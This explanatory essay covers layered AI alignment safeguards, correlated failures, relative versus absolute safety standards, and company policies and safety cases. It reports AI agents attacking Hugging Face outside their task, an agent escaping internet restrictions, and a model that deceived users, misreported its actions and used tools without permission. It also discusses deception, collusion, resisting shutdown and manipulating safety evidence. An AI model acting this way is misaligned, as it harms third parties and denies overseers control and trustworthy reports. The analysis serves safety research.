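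*Defence in depth* is the engineering term for using several overlapping protections. Nuclear power plants, for example, have surveillance and emergency systems in case normal operation goes wrong. People often picture the idea as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI safety will come from this approach and not from one brilliant idea. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers are already adopting defence in depth.

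### The arithmetic of joint failure

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether alignment techniques fail independently enough for defence in depth to work. They first compared a developer who relies on a single scheme that fails 1% of the time with one who uses ten schemes that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of the ten is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten schemes fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is ten times the risk of relying on the single scheme.

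Real schemes probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a developer uses three schemes, each of which fails 10% of the time, and that one condition defeats all three. It might be that the model has learned to deceive its overseers. If this condition has a probability of 5%, each scheme must fail about 5.3% of the time when the condition is absent, to bring its total to 10%. If those other failures are independent, the chance that all three schemes fail is

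0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. With full independence it would have been 0.1%, which is 50 times lower. The shared condition accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, so a fourth scheme with the same weakness would achieve almost nothing, and neither would a hundredth. Halving the probability of the condition would roughly halve the risk.

For two schemes with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to AI safeguards, is

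P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. Two schemes that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1.

### When the worse scheme is the better addition

Suppose that a company already uses scheme A, which fails 10% of the time, and can afford one more. Scheme B also fails 10% of the time, but mostly alongside A: it fails in eight out of ten cases in which A fails. Scheme C fails 40% of the time, independently of A. The chances that nothing works are

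A alone: 10%

A with B: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

A with C: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%.

The company should add C to A, because C works in six out of ten cases where A fails, while B works in only two. On its own, C is four times as likely to fail as B and would rank last in a fair test of the three schemes, so a company with no scheme should start with A or B.

C can be the better addition even if its failures are somewhat correlated with A's. By the formula above, A and C together would fail 8% of the time, the same as A and B, if the correlation between A and C were about 0.27. At any higher correlation, B is the better addition. A company that guesses the correlation could easily be off by 0.27.

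Dung and Mai similarly think researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, even over techniques that fail less often. This also makes searching for new schemes more attractive, since a mediocre one could still be useful if it is different enough. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for AI agents and found that a safeguard's accuracy did not predict what it added to the others, and that similar safeguards tended to fail together.

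### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one technique. Debate, for instance, fails if falsehoods are as easy to argue for as the truth. Dung and Mai concentrated on seven general ones that could affect very different techniques:

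1. *Cost:* developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
2. *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
3. *Deception:* models start faking good behaviour early in training.
4. *Collusion:* AI systems that should check each other work together against people.
5. *Emergent misalignment:* training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
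6. *Checking:* judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. *Generalization:* good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

They assessed RLHF, RLAIF, debate, iterated amplification and three other techniques. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a weak supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor's imperfect guidance. In *representation engineering*, developers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

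In the table, a cross means Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable to the failure mode, a dash means they did not, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
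| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

Dangerous generalization is the most common failure mode, affecting six of the seven techniques. Scientist AI is the exception because it does not rely on training a goal-directed system to behave well. Capability, deception, emergent misalignment and checking each affect four techniques.

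RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people, so the model has no AI evaluator to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to how developers use these techniques. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then adjust its behaviour, relying on somebody's ability to judge its answers. Dung and Mai conclude that depending on these three techniques alone would be very risky.

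Scientist AI differs most from the three. Its only definite weakness is lower capability, which is not a problem for any of them. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so they doubt that private companies would build it, but they suggest that publicly funded projects might.

#### How far the table rests on judgment

Dung and Mai reached all 49 entries through short arguments from the literature rather than by measurement, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". For example, they credit debate with resisting deception because of mathematical results in which honest strategies succeed. Those results depend on idealized assumptions, and somebody who doubts the assumptions could reasonably change the entry to a cross.

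Some entries also disagree with the accompanying text. According to the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text describes both as possible among the AI systems that work on different subtasks. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and falls behind representation engineering, which has two. The text also calls capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has only a question mark for that entry. Dung and Mai kept both mismatches in the version they published in 2026.

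Counting crosses can mislead even if every entry is correct, because some conditions are much more likely than others. Suppose there is a 70% chance that developers refuse to pay for an expensive technique, and five other conditions each have an independent 5% chance of occurring. If a cross means the technique is certain to fail under that condition, a technique whose only cross is for cost fails 70% of the time, while one with crosses for the other five conditions fails about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

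#### Choosing a pair

Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering. Debate is supposed to expose the deception that could defeat representation engineering, and representation engineering avoids debate's problems with capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and checking. Dangerous generalization is the only failure mode they list for both. In 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art general system that used debate in training, and they called for more research on how to do it. Kenton and colleagues made a start in 2026 by training a model with a critic, though only on mathematics problems.

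Two techniques can fail together quite often without sharing a failure mode. The table doesn't show this because it covers one condition at a time. For example, Scientist AI and representation engineering have no cross in common, so by the same reasoning they look like an even better pair. But suppose there is a 70% chance that developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and an independent 20% chance that models learn deception early. There is then a 14% chance that both happen, leaving developers without Scientist AI and with representation engineering that may not work.

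### How often AI systems fail together

Nobody can yet measure how often alignment schemes would fail together in an AGI. The closest evidence comes from AI judges, which matter because RLAIF and many versions of debate depend on them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 of the 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

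Kohli converted the average correlation ρ into an *effective number* of judges. For n judges it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge was about as accurate as the whole panel on these questions, and more accurate on two other sets of questions.

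As models improve, their errors may become less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes also became more similar as their capabilities rose, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, schemes in which one AI checks another will lose some of their protection as people come to depend on them more.

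*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in recent models. Three leading judges from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across a larger group of leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies as within one company.

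When Hossain and colleagues added five less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only the three best judges reached 93.3%, because weak judges can outvote strong ones. Schemes A and C are different because either could prevent the catastrophe by itself. C's mistakes could not stop A from working, so adding C could only lower the chance that both would fail.

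In all these experiments, the models' mistakes were unintentional. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against deliberate attempts to make a model do harmful things. The safeguards did not fail independently, although some worked in quite different ways. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Combining different mechanisms therefore does not guarantee independent failures, because the same cases may be hard for all of them.

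#### Correlated protections can still help

Software engineers have faced this problem too. In 1986 Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers from two universities the same specification for a missile-defence program. The programmers worked without communicating, and Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

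Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to particularly difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Alignment schemes could have a similar weakness if they all start from the same mistaken account of what people want.

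But Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, using the majority vote as the output. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases and a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed. By their figures, a group would have failed less than once on average if the programs had failed independently. Correlation therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining improvement was still substantial.

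### Schemes that do not fit together

Developers can only combine schemes that are compatible. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit easily into current training methods. But all four are marked as vulnerable to deception and generalization failures, so a developer could use all of them and still be exposed to both. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to add because they assume a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training methods, and nobody knows whether it can work alongside the others.

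Dung and Mai suggest keeping some incompatible techniques in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a training method intended to prevent this. A reserve is useful only if developers notice the problem in time, and they might not if models hide it.

Combining safeguards also blocks more harmless requests. If a company uses ten safeguards and each independently blocks 5% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure can be much higher than separate tests suggest. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven of their safeguards together, the system refused 83% of harmless requests, although measurements of each safeguard by itself had implied 60%.

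A high cost can even reverse the choice between B and C. Suppose that C is so expensive that there is a 5% chance the company will eventually abandon both A and C, and that the system is then certain to fail. The total risk with A and C is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 100% = 8.8%,

which is worse than the 8% for A and B.

### Opponents that look for the holes

One critic of Dung and Mai's paper objected that methods from fields like nuclear engineering are inappropriate for powerful AI. Unlike a reactor, an intelligent opponent can look for weaknesses in the safety systems meant to contain it, and it could make protections fail at the same time even if their failures had never been correlated before.

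If the objection is right, a single strong scheme may be better than many weak ones. Suppose each scheme has a strength, and an AI can defeat any scheme weaker than itself. An AI of strength 5 will then get through ten schemes of strength 4, but not one of strength 6. In that case, developers should spend their money on strengthening one scheme.

An earlier essay in favour of combining techniques, *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), concedes much of this. It describes independence as perhaps the weakest assumption in the argument, since a sufficiently powerful misaligned AGI might defeat every protection at once. But it points out that the AGI would not know exactly which protections people had in place. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the AGI has read the developers' published research or helped design the protections.

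The objection is most convincing for safeguards around an AI that is already hostile. Dung and Mai mainly considered training methods meant to stop an AI from becoming hostile, and while those methods are working there may be no hostile AI to coordinate the failures. If deception emerges early, however, a hostile AI is already present during training. The entries for deception therefore deserve more weight, and the four techniques that are easiest to combine all have crosses in those entries.

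### False confidence from counting layers

A long list of protections can make a system seem safer than it is. In the three-scheme example, a developer who assumed the schemes fail independently would calculate a 0.1% chance of failure when the real chance was about 5%. If the developer would accept a risk of up to 1%, this mistake would lead it to release a system it should have held back.

Agreement between protections can be misleading for the same reason. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their votes had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right about 99.99% of the time. A company that assumed independence would expect about one mistake in 10,000 unanimous approvals but would get about 900.

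Dung and Mai's method is a better check than counting schemes. For each condition that could defeat one scheme, developers can ask which of the others would still work and, where possible, test the whole combination under that condition. If none of the others would work, the system is no safer in that condition than it would be with a single scheme.

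## When a scheme is good enough to rely on

A company that knows roughly how often its schemes fail together still has to decide whether that rate is low enough to train or release a powerful system. It could judge a scheme by a *relative* standard, which the scheme meets if relying on it leaves less risk than not using it. Or it could use an *absolute* standard, which the scheme meets only if the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, whatever anyone else does. A leaky lifeboat meets the relative standard when the ship is sinking, but it would fail a safety inspection, which applies an absolute standard.

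### One scheme, several baselines

Suppose a company has a scheme for building AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, a careless rival will build AGI with a 40% risk. Relying on the scheme halves the risk, as long as the company's AGI takes the place of the rival's. Now suppose everyone could wait two years instead, and research in that time would cut the risk to 10%. Relying on the scheme today would then double the risk. Two people can agree that the scheme leaves a 20% risk and still disagree about using it, because they expect different things to happen without it.

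An absolute standard leads to the same result in both cases. If people will accept at most a 1% risk, the scheme fails, and so does building AGI after a two-year wait. The company still has to decide what to do about its rival, but under this standard it can't call a 20% risk safe just because the alternative was 40%.

In practice, the company won't know whether its rival would wait. If q is the chance that it would, waiting leaves a risk of

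0.1q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 − 0.3q,

which is less than 20% if q is greater than two-thirds. The company should therefore wait only if it is fairly confident that the rival will too.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that American AI companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. But in the example, a company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe would wait if it knew that its rival would, because a 10% risk is better than 20%. A company that also wants the profits of being first might race either way. If companies are racing only because they can't be sure their rivals will wait, they may slow down once they can check on each other. Somebody will need to make the others slow down if they want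 to win.

The example also assumed that the company's AGI would replace the rival's. If the rival builds its own anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%,

which is worse than the 40% that would have resulted if the company had stayed out. The company then does good only if its presence makes the rival safer. To break even, it would have to bring the rival's risk down from 40% to 25%, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%. A company can't meet the relative standard just by showing that its own system is safer than its competitors' systems.

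### Who assumes which baseline

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Compared with their baseline, a world in which nobody builds it, every known alignment scheme adds risk. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes a milder case. People who feared a machine that could wipe out humanity had often planned to build a safer machine first and had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. AI Impacts thought preventing the dangerous machine was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration.

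Whether this baseline is realistic depends partly on who is choosing. A company can decline to build superintelligence but can't stop its competitors from building it, though governments might be able to.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies an absolute standard first and a relative one only in an emergency. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. His main goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Byrnes's 2026 comparison applies only to the emergency,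 since he assumes that attempts to stop AI development have already failed.

AI companies usually cite their competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets an absolute standard, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not increase.

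This way of reasoning is unstable because each company is part of the others' baseline. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of Anthropic, and Anthropic relaxes its own because of OpenAI, both can truthfully say they are responding to a competitor, but neither will have asked whether they could have waited together.

### Anthropic drops an unconditional promise

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0 (February 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not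 yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. Anthropic's plan for such AI includes keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

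The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
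- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that prompted the change. Anthropic also admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either commitment applies.

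If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that other companies' systems pose unavoidable risks anyway. But it must then publish a risk report that compares its safeguards with its competitors' and explains how the comparison affected the decision. If this reasoning is a major factor, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is valuable because readers can see how dangerous Anthropic thinks a model is as well as how it compares with others.

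Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because it would then have to adopt very burdensome protections or even pause.

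Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post thought the change was massive, because Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier policy as unconditional when it could have written that it would follow the policy if others did.

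The commenter seems right about the size of the change. A promise to meet an absolute standard is most useful when competitors are reckless, because that is when a company is most tempted to lower the standard. But Anthropic may be right that keeping the promise would have done harm. That depends on how much a leading company's pause would influence its rivals, which nobody had tested.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.4, effective from July, still included the appendix on competitors.

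### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though this was not part of their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage.

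He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, he considered current models an excellent source of insight. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and researchers used the time well, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk. In the invented example, this would mean that two years of waiting could make the 20% risk much smaller.

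But Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. As in the February policy, Anthropic treats waiting as useful if others wait and potentially harmful if they don't. Outside evaluators could help companies learn whether their rivals were keeping their promises.

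On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He judges Anthropic by whether it makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Anthropic hopes to do this through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He conceded that this strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

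A company needs this kind of influence if its AGI will not replace its rivals'. As some evidence for it, Amodei says that other companies often take an interest in a safety practice after losing a few recruits to Anthropic because of it. He doesn't show that the effect is large enough to make up for the faster race. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are inadequate. He also wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to Anthropic pausing alone.

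#### How much time the delays gain

Anthropic had meanwhile begun to delay its models unilaterally. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training such a model, it would not use the model for research on future ones.

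Lifland's group estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly low. The group also estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule while AI progress accelerated, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would gain about two months. These figures come from an uncertain model of future progress, but they suggest that a company can announce a substantial delay without gaining much time for safety.

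Outsiders may also struggle to confirm that a delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned the delay in its stock market filing, where false statements carry legal risks. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished.

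Amodei and Lifland still disagree, mainly about how long people need to wait. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, and he puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. If Lifland is right, American companies can't wait long enough without losing their lead unless China slows down too, which is why he puts so much weight on an international agreement. If the wait needed is closer to a year, coordination within the United States might almost be enough.

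### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. thezvi quoted the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

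The decision shows that waiting was an option for at least one release. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a model when doing so was expensive, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further for later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users. Jain also described the failure as a decline from the previous model. If GPT-6 Astra was itself too dangerous, a new model could match it on every test and still fail an absolute standard.

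Around the same time, OpenAI made a larger sacrifice by pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

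These decisions make it hard to claim that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic and OpenAI both waited without a binding agreement, and neither immediately stopped competing. But they waited for weeks or months, while much of the argument about baselines concerns years.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An absolute standard requires a reason to think that a system is safe, which engineers in other industries often present as a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

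A safety case has three parts. The *claim* states what is safe, and in what setting. The *argument* divides the claim into smaller steps that would together establish it. The *evidence*, such as test results, supports each step.

Anthropic's policy contains an outline of such a case for alignment. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive material, for example inside an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. The claim is that the systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. A developer could support it with some combination of these steps:

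1. *The model can't do it.* Tests show that it is unable to carry out sabotage without anyone noticing.
2. *The model won't try.* Evidence shows that it has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.
3. *People would stop it.* Monitoring, code review and limits on access would prevent serious damage.

Anthropic expects early cases to rely mainly on the model's inability, which is the simplest step to defend but weakens as models improve. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but it found that reaching the threshold was increasingly hard to rule out and considered the assessment more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

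#### When a step fails

Suppose that a company will accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophic sabotage. Its model is capable of sabotage, so the case depends on the other two steps. The company's evidence suggests a 5% chance that the model would try and a 10% chance that an attempt would get past the safeguards. The risk is then

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%,

and the case succeeds. Then the model does badly on new tests of honesty, and the company can no longer defend a figure below 40% for the chance that it would try. The risk rises to 4% and the case fails.

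This removes the company's reason for calling the model safe enough, though it doesn't show that the model will cause a catastrophe. The company could retrain the model or restrict its use, then make a new case for its safety. It could also improve its safeguards until no more than 2.5% of attempts get past them, which would bring the risk back to 1%. If it can do none of these, it should not rely on the model.

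The failed step may also weaken another one. If the safeguards depend on reading the model's own account of its actions, a dishonest model will get past them more often than earlier tests suggested. If it gets past them 30% of the time, the risk is 12%. So the company has to check for correlated failures whenever a step fails, instead of changing only one number. For the most capable systems, Anthropic's policy also recommends that developers consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence in the safety case.

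OpenAI has already had to repair an argument in this way. After the Hugging Face attack, it concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a model. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its frontier models that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also thought companies should train such models without live internet access. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it depends more on containment and monitoring. When it gives a model wider access, it must depend more on alignment, the part of the argument it trusts least during training.

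#### OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should set limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested before training has to stop.
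- **Containment.** They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems should watch for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause a training run before it does harm.

These measures could supply evidence for a safety case. OpenAI did not claim that it could already make a rigorous one, and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It thought it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

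Requiring a safety case during training is better than waiting until release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, so a case written just before release would have come too late. But the requirement's value depends heavily on who judges the case, because a company that writes its own case, sets its own standard and decides whether it has passed can approve almost anything.

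### If nothing would pass

One objection to a strict absolute standard is that no current scheme could meet it. OpenAI can't fully rely on alignment, and Anthropic won't guarantee the safety of highly advanced AI. If every scheme fails, the standard can't help a company choose between them. The most careful companies might also fall behind because they obey the standard while others ignore it.

The usual reply is that if no scheme can meet a reasonable standard, nobody should rely on any. An inspector who finds that all ten bridges in a region are unsafe does not lower the standard until one passes. Similarly, the best alignment scheme available may still not be good enough to rely on.

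People who can't wait, such as the developers in Byrnes's emergency, may still have to use the least risky scheme, but they can admit that it fails the absolute standard. Admitting this would give everyone else a reason to help end the emergency, whereas calling the scheme safe would suggest the problem was under control.

A harder problem is that companies may avoid finding out whether they have failed. GovAI's point about Anthropic's old policy applies to any strict standard, since a company that must stop when it discovers a danger has a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic's answer is that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such decisions to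 be contentious because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers them to trusting the companies. He sees more promise in limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research, which would slow them down without requiring anyone to decide whether a safety case was good enough.

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They endorsed this standard on the day Amodei published his second essay, and it would apply even if no scheme ever met it. They proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether developers could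 reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.
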